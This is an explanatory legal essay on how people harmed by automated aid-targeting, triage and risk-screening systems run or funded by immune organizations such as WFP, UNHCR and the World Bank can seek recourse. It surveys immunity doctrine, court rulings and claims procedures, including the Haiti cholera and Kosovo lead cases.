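# Recourse for people harmed by AI systems run by organizations immune from suit

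## Organizations that cannot be sued and the automated decisions they make

The United Nations, its agencies and the development banks decide, or help governments decide, who receives aid, whose requests staff handle first and who should be treated as a risk. Software now does part of this sorting. A person wronged in this way by a national ministry could often sue it, but mostly cannot sue these organizations, because the states that created them agreed to give them immunity in national courts. The substitutes are scattered across claims procedures, appeals within aid programmes, inspection panels, ombudsmen, data commissions and staff tribunals.

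In November 2022 a Syrian refugee in Arsal, in northern Lebanon, learned by text message that his family's monthly cash from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, would stop in January. Syria Direct, in *Despair among Syrians cut off from UN cash assistance in Lebanon* (2022), calls him Abu Firas, a pseudonym. He had four children and a pregnant wife, had struggled to find work for more than two years and owed about $250. His family's UN cash came to about $75 a month.

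The message gave budget constraints as the reason. A budget shortfall explains why some families lost aid, but not why his was among them. The agencies leave most of that choice to a formula. WFP's *Targeting and Access to Assistance*, written for the next yearly cycle, told refugees that selection "is mostly done based on a mathematical formula". Nothing in Syria Direct's reporting shows that the formula assessed his household incorrectly. With so little money, even a perfect ranking would have cut off families in deep poverty.

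If he still thought the decision was wrong, he could not realistically sue in any year. He could call a hotline, and in some years refugees could also lodge a claim with the agencies that had turned them down. But for the cycle from November 2026 to June 2027, the *Cash Assistance* page of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, rules out any appeal against selection.

### What immunity from suit is

An international organization is a body with its own legal personality that states set up under a treaty or similar instrument. The lawyer Alyssa Yamamoto takes this definition from the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, in *UN-Apologetic* and counts some 600 such organizations. Legal personality means that the organization itself, not its member states, signs contracts, owns property and brings claims. The International Court of Justice recognized the UN's legal personality in 1949, after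 the assassination of a UN mediator in Palestine, when it held that the UN could itself seek reparation from the responsible state. A charity handing out food does not have this international legal personality. Veber (2024) points out in *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid* that national law governs non-governmental organizations.

Immunity from suit prevents a national court from hearing a claim against an organization, whatever the claim's merits. The court therefore does not consider whether the formula behind an automated decision was accurate or fair.

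Immunity from suit can rest on several legal texts at once. The first is usually the organization's founding treaty. Article 105 of the UN Charter, for example, gives the UN the immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) spells these out, and its Section 2 gives the UN, its property and its assets immunity from "every form of legal process". A similar convention for the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, followed in 1947. According to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), governments have often used the two conventions as models when a new organization sets up its headquarters in their country. The resulting headquarters agreement, a treaty between the organization and its host country, is another source of immunity. Some countries add a national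 statute. The United States has had one since 1945, and in 2019 its Supreme Court read that statute as giving organizations only the narrower immunity that foreign states now have.

States grant these protections to preserve the organization's independence. An organization with nearly two hundred members could not work if any one member's courts could direct its operations or seize its funds. Refugees also benefit from this independence. Veber notes that Bangladesh, Lebanon, Malaysia and the United States have asked UNHCR for biometric data on refugees. If local courts had full power over UNHCR, a host government could try to get such data by court order. But the same protections prevent refugees from taking grievances against UNHCR to court, and Yamamoto argues that the internal procedures are too weak to make up for this.

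An organization's immunity can be absolute, covering everything it does, or functional, covering only what it does in pursuit of its purposes. The Charter's wording is functional and that of section 2 is absolute, which is one reason lawyers still argue about how far the UN's immunity should reach. Even a court that applied functional immunity would probably refuse to hear a case like Abu Firas's, because choosing who gets food aid is central to WFP's purpose.

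An organization can waive (give up) its immunity for one case or for a class of claims. Under section 2 of the United Nations Convention, the UN must waive its immunity expressly and for the particular case. Even then, the waiver does not extend to "any measure of execution", so a claimant who won in court could not have the UN's bank account seized to collect.

Immunity from suit does not remove liability, so an immune organization that has broken the law may still owe compensation. In 1999 the International Court of Justice upheld the immunity of a UN human rights expert whom Malaysian companies had sued, but it added, in a passage Yamamoto quotes, that the UN "may be required to bear responsibility for the damage" its acts cause. Such claims go to other modes of settlement, which section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide for private law disputes. The International Law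 Commission went further in its 2011 draft articles, which hold an organization responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Critics reply that the draft goes beyond existing law.

An incorrect score does not necessarily violate anyone's legal rights. A household poor enough for aid may miss out because of a bad formula and still have no legal right to the money, even if the organization responsible could be sued.

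Immunity also weakens newer laws on data and AI. Veber examines whether European Union rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, apply to humanitarian organizations. On paper they partly do, but Veber argues that immunity generally prevents any authority from enforcing them, whether or not an activity falls within their scope. In practice, this leaves each organization governed by internal rules that it writes itself.

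### Three kinds of automated decision

An automated decision here means a decision about a person that a statistical model or rule-based program makes or largely determines, even if an official signs it. The definition is wide because much of what people now call humanitarian AI is simple arithmetic, and a family can lose its income as easily through a simple calculation as through a neural network.

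**Eligibility** decisions settle who gets aid. Lebanon has the best-documented example. Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, built and tested a model to direct more than $380 million a year in cash to Syrian refugees there. It is a relative of the proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's poverty from observable facts such as family size, housing and possessions. In its usual form such a formula is a weighted sum:

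predicted spending = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a recorded fact about the household. Each b is a weight, which analysts estimate from the surveyed spending of a sample of households. The program computes a figure for every household on file and ranks the households by it, and the budget determines the cut-off. The Lebanese model uses records that the agencies already hold, so nobody has to survey the whole refugee population. Altındağ and colleagues found that its accuracy was comparable to that of a short proxy means test, and that a few data fields accounted for most of the small differences.

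The tool uses conventional statistics. WFP calls it an "econometric formula", and nothing in the agencies' descriptions points to machine learning of the kind behind chatbots or face recognition. It is still in use. According to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), the agencies applied a formula for the cycle that began in June 2026, and also gave priority to areas hit by the recent conflict and to families facing high protection risks. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) advises staff that no targeting approach perfectly captures everyone in need. The usual measure of this problem is the exclusion error, the share of people who meet the criterion of need but are not selected.

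**Triage** decisions determine whose case comes first, and the harm they cause is mostly delay. There is little documentation of them. UNHCR's *CareLine* page describes a tool that its Asia and Pacific bureau developed for the thousands of emails it receives from refugees every month. CareLine picks out likely duplicates, sorts requests into categories and supports triage, so that each message reaches the right team sooner. UNHCR stresses that its staff still make all decisions affecting individuals. But choosing the order in which staff read messages is also a decision about people, and an urgent plea that the software wrongly marks as a duplicate could sit unread. On that page, UNHCR gives no error rate and does not explain how a refugee would learn of such a mistake.

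A second UNHCR project, described in its AI strategy (UNHCR, 2025), is a tool in development that would use machine learning to find bottlenecks in refugee status determination, the procedure by which the agency decides whether someone is a refugee. UNHCR says the tool is meant to help managers assign interpreters and other resources, and that the agency does not intend to automate the eligibility decision.

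Better evidence of what goes wrong when software is used in asylum cases comes from the British government. Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* (2026), an opinion article by the migration researcher Mona Hedaya, reports on British trials of AI tools that summarize asylum interviews and retrieve policy information. The Home Office found that the tools saved time but that some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Parts of the practice are likely unlawful, according to a later legal opinion for the campaign group Open Rights Group, and an asylum seeker in Britain can make that argument to a judge.

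**Risk** decisions determine whom officials flag over fraud, security or travel. On fraud, UNHCR's strategy describes AI models that look for anomalies in registration, beneficiary and resettlement data, partly to catch what it calls "beneficiary-driven misrepresentation". UNHCR registers about 100,000 refugees a month, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many families. It is hard to tell how much UNHCR uses the models, because the strategy says that it "is using" them but lists them under projects it is still "designing and developing". The strategy also doesn't say what happens to a flagged family or whether the family gets a chance to respond.

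The screening of travellers for risk is better documented. The UN owns a program called goTravel and supplies it to governments, which use it to analyse the passenger data that airlines send before a flight lands. According to the United Nations' *goTravel FAQ*, the software developed from a system that the Netherlands donated, and governments want it because Security Council resolutions require them to collect such data. Mongolia runs it in a unit set up in December 2023. HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling* reports that officials there use routes, patterns and other risk indicators to pick out high-risk travellers, and can also compare names with national and international watchlists. The indicators may just be rules that an analyst wrote.

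Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, responded to the programme with a position paper (2023). She objected to the lack of remedies as much as to the software. Biometric Update's *UN's counter terrorist travel biometrics poses human rights risk* quotes her as saying that the UN was handing states a powerful tool "without any practical or legal recourse to prevent or sanction such misuse".

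### Running a system and financing one

UNHCR and WFP ran the process that cut off Abu Firas. They held the data, chose the families and sent the messages, so only they could correct a mistake.

Recourse is different when an organization funds a system that a government operates. Lebanon's welfare scheme for its own poor also ranks applicants by a proxy means test. The Star's *In Middle East, poor miss out as 'faulty' algorithms target aid* (2023) counted Lebanon among nine Arab countries using such a test with World Bank funding, and found that none of them had disclosed the full details of the metrics. One woman in the poor northern region of Akkar, who had applied more than a year earlier and been refused, was calling a government hotline twice a week to ask why. Her dispute is with a Lebanese authority, which does not have the Bank's immunity in Lebanon's courts, though a lawsuit there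 may be slow or more than she can afford. A complaint against the Bank would have to be about whether it followed its own policies when it financed and supervised the project. Responsibility is divided in the same way in Jordan's cash transfer programme.

goTravel fits neither description neatly, since the UN supplies the software and the state decides whom to stop. Kenya's refugee camps are more tangled still. In 2025 the government entered 102,177 refugee households into its national social registry. WFP and UNHCR, as WFP (2025) reported, then used the registry data to refine the sorting of refugees into four categories of need, in a scheme that the two agencies lead jointly with the Kenyan refugee department. WFP's account does not explain how the data become a category, so whether a formula, a set of rules or a committee does the work is unclear. From August the two less needy categories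 received no food rations. In Kakuma camp this cut off about a third of 300,000 residents, according to allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, an article by three researchers who interviewed people there.

WFP reported an intensive communication campaign and a joint recourse mechanism that moved some households into a higher category. But *Reduced Rations* (Nakuwa, 2025) quotes Dominic Longolol, an interpreter who had lost his job and whose family was placed in the fourth category, as saying, "No one explained the criteria." He would need the Kenyan government to correct an error in the registry, but WFP and UNHCR to correct an error in how they used it, and he could hardly know which kind of error had affected him.

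### The routes that exist

Abu Firas, the woman in Akkar and Longolol would each start from a different row of this table.

| Route | Who may use it | Does the result bind the organization? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit in a national court | Anyone with a legal claim, if the organization waives immunity or an exception applies | Yes, though a UN waiver does not allow seizure of assets |
| Claims procedure under section 29 | People with a private law claim against the UN | A settlement or arbitral award does, but the UN first decides whether the claim qualifies |
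| Programme appeal | Households refused aid or given less, where the agency offers an appeal | The agency can change its decision; no outside body can make it |
| Accountability mechanism of a development bank | People whom a bank-financed project harms or may harm | No; the mechanism reports to the board, which decides what to do |
| Ombudsman or data commission | People on a particular list or in a particular set of files | Depends on the body: some decide, others recommend |
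| Administrative tribunal | Staff and former staff | Yes |
| Claim against a government, contractor or software supplier | Anyone with a claim under the relevant national law | No; it binds only the defendant |

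## How immunity stops a lawsuit, and the exceptions courts allow

A judge hearing a claim against an international organization normally has to deal with immunity before looking at the facts. This involves four questions, though their order varies between countries: which treaty or statute protects the organization; whether it has waived its immunity; whether an exception applies, such as the one for commercial activity; and, if none does, whether dismissing the case would violate the claimant's right to a court. American judges usually dismiss claims against UN bodies after answering the first two. Some European judges go on to the fourth, and a few claimants have won on that question, mostly employees of smaller organizations.

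### Which treaty or statute applies

Reinisch (2025), the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, gives the widest survey of the rulings in *Third report on the settlement of disputes*. He notes that lawyers largely read the 1946 Convention's phrase "every form of legal process" as absolute immunity. Development banks' charters, by contrast, generally list the places where people may sue instead of granting blanket immunity. The World Bank's main lending arm accepts suits in any member country where it has an office, has appointed an agent to receive legal papers or has issued securities. Its property is safe from seizure only until a court gives final judgment.

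Litigation in New York against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, has depended on this first question. The plaintiffs, victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their relatives, accuse UNRWA of knowingly letting Hamas use its buildings. The 1946 Convention covers the UN's subsidiary organs, which are bodies the UN creates within itself. Specialized agencies, which have their own founding treaties, cannot rely on it. A separate 1947 convention was written for them, but the United States never joined it. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, points out that some specialized agencies are instead protected under the 1945 American statute, but only if the government has designated them, which it had not done for UNRWA.

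In July 2024 the Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was absolutely immune. In April 2025 the Trump administration argued that UNRWA was instead a specialized agency, partly because the UN did not control its daily work. Judge Analisa Torres rejected that argument and dismissed the case on 30 September 2025. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*, she relied on General Assembly resolutions and a UN organization chart, and gave little weight to either administration's statement. She also refused to make an exception for breaches of jus cogens, the few rules, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart. The blog's commentator agreed with the result but thought the judge was wrong to make the plaintiffs disprove immunity, because a defendant would normally have to prove that defence.

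The plaintiffs' appeal (No. 25-2837) was pending in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, at the end of January 2026. That month three former attorneys general and other former officials and scholars asked to file a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Holtzman Vogel's *Motion of Former National Security and Foreign Policy Officials* (2026) argues that judges should defer to the executive on such matters and that the 1946 Convention protects only "the United Nations", not UNRWA. Transnational Litigation Blog expected the dismissal to stand. If the appeals court instead accepted this narrow reading of the Convention, other bodies that the General Assembly created, including UNHCR, could lose their absolute immunity in American courts.

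### Waiver

Organizations protected by the 1946 Convention rarely waive their immunity. The World Food Programme (WFP) told the International Law Commission that it "does not have a practice of waiving its immunity from legal process". The UN Secretary-General and the head of the Food and Agriculture Organization, who share authority over WFP, decide on any exception. The UN does not normally appear in local courts and instead asks the country's foreign ministry to speak for it.

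Some courts have found waivers in contracts. In 2007 Nigeria's Supreme Court held that a reinsurance organization had given up its immunity by agreeing with a builder that disputes could go to the Lagos High Court. Aid recipients have no contract that could contain such a clause. A few treaties require an organization to waive its immunity. The European Space Agency must do so when immunity "would impede the course of justice". In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal denied the agency immunity because the people suing it had no effective remedy against its refusals to waive.

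American courts have treated the development banks' charters as a kind of limited standing waiver of immunity. In 1967 a court in Washington let a borrower sue the Inter-American Development Bank on this basis. Later rulings, as Reinisch recounts, confined the waiver to a bank's external dealings, so its own employees could not sue. Bangladesh's Supreme Court also distinguished external from internal activities in 2017, but it held that the World Bank's immunity covered only the external ones, so an employee could challenge her dismissal.

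### The commercial activity exception

A government that rents an office or buys cement abroad can no longer expect immunity if it fails to pay. Some courts apply the same rule to international organizations. In 1982 Italian judges let FAO's landlord sue over rent, though their ruling also relied on a reservation Italy had made to the immunity treaty. In 1999 an appeals court in Kenya let a steel company sue a regional development bank for breach of contract over a loan. The claimants in such cases are mostly landlords, builders, suppliers and employees. None of those in Reinisch's survey of this exception were asking an organization for aid.

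In the United States the exception comes from the law on foreign states, which the 1945 statute extends to organizations. It lifts immunity when the lawsuit is "based upon" one of three things:

- a commercial activity carried on in the United States;
- an act in the United States connected with a commercial activity elsewhere;
- an act abroad, connected with a commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

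The leading case, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, concerned a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent money for the plant on condition that its owner meet environmental standards. Nearby residents said that the plant had damaged their health, environment and livelihoods, and that IFC had negligently paid out the loan without enforcing its conditions. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected IFC's claim to absolute immunity and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the exception.

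The residents then lost because the federal appeals court in Washington found that their suit was based on conduct in India. Writing for the court in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation*, Rogers (2021) looked for the "gravamen", or core, of the complaint. She compared it with an earlier case in which a woman had bought a European rail pass in the United States and was then injured boarding a train in Austria. The sale itself was not wrongful, so that suit was based on events in Austria. Likewise, IFC's decisions in Washington would have harmed nobody if the plant in India had not operated as it did. The residents argued that only IFC's own conduct should count, and all of that had taken place in Washington. Rogers replied that, under the statute, a suit can be based upon the conduct of a third party, such as the plant's owner. The residents' fallback argument, that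 IFC had waived its immunity, failed because the same court had already rejected it in 2017.

*Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court*, an EJIL: Talk! commentary on the trial judge's similar ruling a year earlier, sharply criticizes this reasoning. The judge refused to hold that the last act before the injury always decides where a case belongs, because that rule would shield organizations from many ordinary negligence claims. But he then gave great weight to the "point of contact" with the victim, which in practice is nearly the same thing. The commentary predicted that organizations would stay immune for almost any project planned at an American headquarters and carried out abroad.

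*Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022) shows that plaintiffs can still sometimes rely on the exception. Cuban doctors sent to work in Brazil alleged that the organization had profited from their forced labour by passing Brazil's payments to Cuba through a bank account in Washington and keeping a fee. The same appeals court allowed that part of their suit to proceed because the conduct at its core, moving money for a fee, was commercial and took place in the United States.

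Few aid decisions look commercial. The Supreme Court doubted whether even a development bank's lending would always count as commercial, and giving away food or cash is much further from trade. The commercial exception therefore does little for people harmed by an organization's main, non-commercial work, as EJIL: Talk! also points out.

### The right to a court

European courts can get round this difficulty by asking what recourse the claimant would still have if the case could not go ahead. The idea became prominent through the case of Waite and Kennedy, two men who worked for the European Space Agency in Darmstadt through outside companies and asked a German labour court to recognize them as the agency's employees. The German courts upheld the agency's immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this restricted the men's rights under Article 6 of the European Convention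 on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over "civil rights and obligations".

Such a restriction is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Protecting the agency's independence was a legitimate aim. To judge proportionality, the Court considered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights", which it called "a material factor". They lost because the agency had its own appeals board.

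National courts have applied this test unevenly, even within one city. In *Siedler v. Western European Union* (2003), the Brussels Labour Court of Appeal examined the staff appeals commission of a European defence organization. It found no provision for enforcing the commission's decisions, no public hearings and no guarantee that decisions would be published. An intergovernmental council appointed the members for only two years, and employees could not object to any of them. The court refused immunity, and Belgium's highest court agreed in 2009. But in 2005 another Brussels court had upheld the European Space Agency's immunity against a company because the company could ask Belgium's delegate to take up its case or go to the agency's ombudsman. The court accepted these as reasonable alternatives, though it conceded that they were not strictly judicial remedies.

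According to Reinisch, most courts examine the alternative to a lawsuit only lightly. The Dutch Supreme Court, for example, accepted a staff tribunal that rarely holds oral hearings. Immunity is harder to defend when there is no alternative at all. In 2022 Austria's Constitutional Court declared the immunity of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, unconstitutional because its staff had nowhere else to take their disputes.

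Outside Europe, Argentina's Supreme Court struck down an organization's immunity on similar grounds as early as 1983. More recently, in *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, observed that a host state "may still have jurisdiction" if the organization does not provide "a reasonable alternative means of dispute resolution". The Covenant has far more parties than the European Convention, but national courts do not generally treat the Committee's views as binding.

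The test has worked least well against the UN. Relatives of people murdered in the 1995 Srebrenica genocide sued both the UN and the Netherlands, whose peacekeepers had been there. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the UN was immune. It saw no reason to think that *Waite and Kennedy* applied to the UN, at least when the UN was acting under Chapter VII of its Charter, which deals with threats to peace. In *Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, holding that the lack of an alternative remedy did not automatically make immunity a breach of the right to a court.

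The scope of that ruling is still unclear. It may apply only to military operations under Chapter VII, or it may mean that the lack of an alternative remedy never decides a case by itself. Pasquet (2021), in *Litigating the Immunities of International Organizations in Europe*, considers the Court's case law ambivalent and notes that lawyers can cite it on either side. He contrasts the search for an alternative remedy with the "no conflict" approach, in which judges treat immunity as a limit already built into the right to a court. Most national courts take the second approach, and it has always led them to uphold immunity. Pasquet objects that these courts then don't consider the claimant's situation at all, although real people bear the consequences.

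English and American judges have upheld immunity most firmly. In 2008 the High Court in London refused to make UNESCO's immunity depend on an alternative remedy, because the treaty granting the immunity was older than the European Convention. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), people suing over the cholera epidemic in Haiti argued that the UN could not claim immunity while failing to provide the settlement procedures required by section 29 of its immunity convention. The Second Circuit held that the UN's immunity did not depend on providing them. The trial judge had accepted that section 29 might well be a binding duty, but found nothing in the convention that made immunity conditional on it. A New York court had reached the same conclusion in 2008, in a case against WFP and other defendants.

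### The case for strong immunity

The UNRWA litigation offers one of the better arguments for keeping immunity as it is. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order withdrawing American funding from UNRWA, and two months later his administration told a court that the agency had no immunity under the 1946 Convention. If immunity depended on the views of the government in office, the risk of a lawsuit would change with every election.

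The UN's lawyers made the underlying argument for immunity in a 1980 case about the Organization of American States. The treaty that creates an organization settles how much influence each member has, usually through votes in a common body. A country that hosts the headquarters or the bank accounts could gain much more influence through its courts. Immunity is the members' "reciprocal pledge" not to seek influence that way. For an aid agency, the danger is greater where it distributes aid than where it has its headquarters, because a host government could use pliant judges to steer food towards its supporters. Even honest courts in different countries might give an agency contradictory orders about the same formula, and the legal costs would come out of money for aid.

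These are good reasons to keep national judges from running an aid programme, but weaker reasons to leave a family with no independent hearing anywhere. Development banks have worked for decades under charters that allow some lawsuits, and Reinisch accepts that a case in a national court may not always hamper an organization's independence. He still thinks that eroding immunity would be unhealthy, and his proposed guidelines combine respect for it with access to justice. The European test has much the same aim. According to EJIL: Talk!, it also has an advantage for organizations, since they can keep their immunity by setting up a decent remedy of their own.

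### Why regulators cannot step in

Immunity also stops data protection authorities, which, unlike courts, can examine a whole system without waiting for a family to sue. The UN Secretariat concluded in 1967 that "every form of legal process" had come to include administrative and executive action, so a regulator cannot order a UN agency to correct a record or pay a fine. The agency's archives are also inviolable, meaning nobody may search them without its consent. WFP claims this protection in its data protection guide. An inspector who suspected a fault in a scoring formula could not demand to see the formula or the household files.

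Immunity also limits European data and AI laws, as Veber argues. She also thinks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has little practical effect on WFP because most of its work is outside the European Union. That is questionable, since WFP has its headquarters in Rome and the GDPR covers data processing connected with an establishment in the Union, even if it takes place elsewhere. The AI Act can also cover humanitarian uses, though an ordinary statistical formula might not count as AI under it. In any case, the European Data Protection Board, on which national regulators sit, accepts that the GDPR leaves the immunities of international organizations intact.

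Veber concedes two limits to her argument. One is that nobody knows what the European Union's Court of Justice would decide. In *Kadi* (2008), the court protected a man whose assets the Union had frozen to carry out UN sanctions, and it put his fundamental rights above the Union's international obligations. But Kadi had sued the Union's institutions, not the UN.

The other limit is indirect pressure. Anyone in the Union who sends personal data to an international organization must make sure it will be well protected there, so the sender may insist on safeguards. The UN objected and asked the Union to state that the GDPR applied neither to UN organizations nor to companies handling data for them. Veber believes the pressure has strongly influenced the agencies' internal rules. It may well lead to safer storage, but it does not give a refugee in Lebanon a regulator who could make WFP recheck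 her score.

### One family's claim in two courts

In a hypothetical case, a Syrian widow lives in Tripoli, Lebanon, with her four young children. The agencies' records still list her brother-in-law, who has a job but moved out two years ago. The formula therefore overestimates the household's spending and ranks it just above the cut-off. She can prove all this, and that with correct records the family would have received cash for the winter. She sues WFP for the money.

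The nearest court is in Lebanon, which has promised the UN immunity by treaty. Lebanon is a party to the Covenant, so she could cite *M.L.D.*, but a Lebanese judge would not have to follow it. Her best chance under the European line of cases is probably in Rome, if an Italian court would hear a case about events in Lebanon. WFP would have treaty immunity there too and would not waive it. The commercial exception would not help her, because choosing who gets aid is not a commercial act like renting an office.

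That leaves her right to a court. Article 6 protects people in disputes over their civil rights, but no law entitles her to this cash, a problem that has little to do with immunity. She might do better under the Italian constitution, which also protects "legitimate interests" and which the judges relied on in the case of FAO's landlord. If the court accepted that she had a protected right or interest, it would then look for a reasonable alternative.

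In a year with a programme appeal, a court that examined the appeal only lightly might be satisfied with it, but one that applied the *Siedler* standards should not be, since the agencies would be judging their own decision. Her argument would be strongest in a year without an appeal, such as the cycle that began in November 2026. WFP would cite *Mothers of Srebrenica* in response, and her lawyer could reply that cash for a widow has nothing to do with Chapter VII. That argument is respectable, but it would take a bold court to accept it. Even a judgment in her favour would not let her seize WFP's assets or correct the files of other families whose relatives had moved out.

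In New York she would lose much sooner. The 1946 Convention applies directly in American courts, WFP would not waive its immunity, and after *Georges* it would make no difference that she had nowhere else to bring her claim. The commercial exception would not apply, because the Convention overrides the 1945 statute. She could use that exception only against an organization protected by the statute alone, and she would have to persuade the court that giving out aid is a commercial activity. Even then, she would probably lose under *Jam*, because although analysts might have written the formula in Washington, the core of her complaint would be that she went a winter without cash in Tripoli.

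## The duty to settle claims outside court

Section 29 of the 1946 Convention, the treaty that would keep the widow's claim out of a New York court, also requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of disputes over contracts and "other disputes of a private law character" to which it is a party. The same duty covers disputes involving officials who have immunity, unless the Secretary-General has waived that immunity. The 1947 convention has a matching clause for the specialized agencies.

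### What counts as a private law claim

Private law governs dealings between people or companies on an equal footing, such as contracts, property and injuries caused by carelessness. Public law governs how authorities use their powers. A pedestrian hit by a UN truck has a private law claim, while someone who objects to a Security Council resolution does not. Most difficult cases fall between these two examples.

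Reinisch cites the drafting history, in which a General Assembly sub-committee observed that the agencies' clause applied to contracts and other matters "incidental to the performance" of an agency's main functions, and not to the functions themselves. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs makes a similar distinction. It treats claims about the UN's constitutional functions as public law, along with "political or policy-related grievances". The Secretary-General used that phrase in a 1995 report and wrote that such grievances usually relate to decisions of the Security Council or the General Assembly, which are very different from a decision about one household's cash transfer.

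The UN decides whether a claim qualifies, on the advice of the same lawyers who defend it against the claim, and the claimant cannot appeal. Under section 30 of the Convention, a disagreement between the UN and a member state can go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both must accept. The 1999 case about the human rights expert sued in Malaysia reached the Court this way, but an individual cannot start the process.

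Governments have occasionally taken up their citizens' claims. Between 1965 and 1967, Belgium and four other European states negotiated compensation for nationals harmed during the UN's operation in the Congo. Refugees are unlikely to get such help from the states they fled.

### Where outsiders can take a claim

People with a UN contract have the clearest route, because their contracts normally include an arbitration clause. Mohamed Ismail Reygal, a contract interpreter for UNHCR, used such a clause, and a sole arbitrator decided his case in 2017. Someone injured at the UN's New York headquarters can also ask for arbitration if negotiations fail, though Reinisch found it unclear whether anyone ever has.

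Most other outsiders have no arbitration clause, so they can arbitrate only if the UN agrees to it after the harm has happened, which it rarely does. In replies to the International Law Commission (2024), Austria reported that private parties hardly ever arbitrate against organizations because it is so expensive. The Netherlands doubted that consultations would help much either, since the two sides may be so unequal.

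The UN's model peacekeeping agreement with host countries provides for a three-member standing claims commission. The Secretary-General appoints one member, the host state appoints another, and the two jointly choose the chair. The UN has never set one up. Each mission instead has a local claims review board, made up entirely of UN staff, which recommends settlements and does not publish its recommendations. To explain the lack of commissions, the UN has pointed to the difficulty of identifying a host government in some places. Some critics suspect that it wants to keep control of what it pays.

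These boards work within limits that the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 June 1998. Two years earlier, the United Nations had estimated that settling outsiders' claims against its peace forces in the former Yugoslavia would cost $15.5 million. The UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1998), usually known as resolution 52/247, restricts such claims in several ways:

- Claimants have six months from the damage, or from when they discovered it, and in any case no more than one year after the mission's mandate ends.
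- Compensation for injury or death cannot normally exceed $50,000 per person. It covers economic losses such as medical costs, lost earnings and burial, but not pain or grief.
- The UN does not pay for damage that was an "operational necessity", such as a road that troops had to block.

The resolution applies only to peacekeeping. WFP and UNHCR have no comparable standing board for people whom they turn down for aid.

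### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, downstream from a camp of UN peacekeepers who had recently arrived from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the camp had polluted a tributary of Haiti's main river. About 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill.

In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the peacekeeping mission for some 5,000 victims. They asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness, as well as clean water, sanitation and a public apology. More than fifteen months later, on 21 February 2013, the UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, replied that considering the claims "would necessarily include a review of political and policy matters". The claims were therefore "not receivable" under section 29.

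The letter did not explain which policies were at stake. Reinisch recounts that critics accused the UN of confusing its functions with the harm it did while carrying them out. If a hotel had let its sewage into the river, its neighbours would have had an ordinary negligence claim. In 2016 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, called the refusal "morally unconscionable" and "legally indefensible".

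The scale of the claims probably mattered too. At the rates the lawyers asked for, paying every victim would have cost around $40 billion, several times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. Resolution 52/247 already capped individual payments, and the total cost was a good reason to negotiate a lower sum, but the cost has no bearing on whether the claims were private or political. The victims then sued in New York and lost in *Georges*.

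Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, apologized to Haitians before the General Assembly on 1 December 2016. "We are profoundly sorry for our role," he said, without accepting legal liability. He proposed a two-year, $400 million programme, funded by voluntary contributions, both to fight cholera and to help the people it had hurt most. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts complained that the UN had raised only about 5% of the money. The little that reached victims mostly funded community projects rather than payments to the people who had filed claims.

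### Lead poisoning in Kosovo

From 1999 the UN governed Kosovo through its mission, UNMIK. After fighting destroyed their neighbourhood in Mitrovica, about 600 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian people ended up in camps near a lead smelter and its waste heaps. The camps were supposed to be temporary, but many families stayed for years. UNMIK had known since 2000 that lead in the area was dangerous, and blood tests later found very high levels in children.

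The families' lawyer filed compensation claims with the UN in 2006. In July 2011 the UN's lawyers rejected them on the ground that they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate and so did not have a private law character. The UN's lawyers later used much the same ground for Haiti.

Unlike the Haitians, these families could also turn to a Human Rights Advisory Panel, which UNMIK had set up in 2006 after Kosovo's ombudsperson lost the power to investigate the mission. The Panel could examine a complaint from anyone who claimed that UNMIK had violated their human rights, and it could recommend a remedy, but the head of the mission decided whether to act on the recommendation. The Panel shelved the lead case in 2010 while the compensation claims were pending and reopened it after the UN rejected them.

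In February 2016, in *N.M. and Others v. UNMIK*, the Panel found that UNMIK had violated the rights of 138 complainants, including the rights to life and health. It recommended that UNMIK publicly acknowledge its failures, apologize and take steps to compensate the complainants for financial and moral damage. In May 2017 the UN expressed "profound regret" and announced a voluntary trust fund for projects to help the affected communities in general. By 2020 the fund had received almost nothing, and the complainants had received no individual compensation.

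The lead case was typical of the Panel's experience. The Panel received about 530 complaints and found violations in some 335 opinions. Its members wrote in their final report that UNMIK had never taken "any meaningful action" on their recommendations.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

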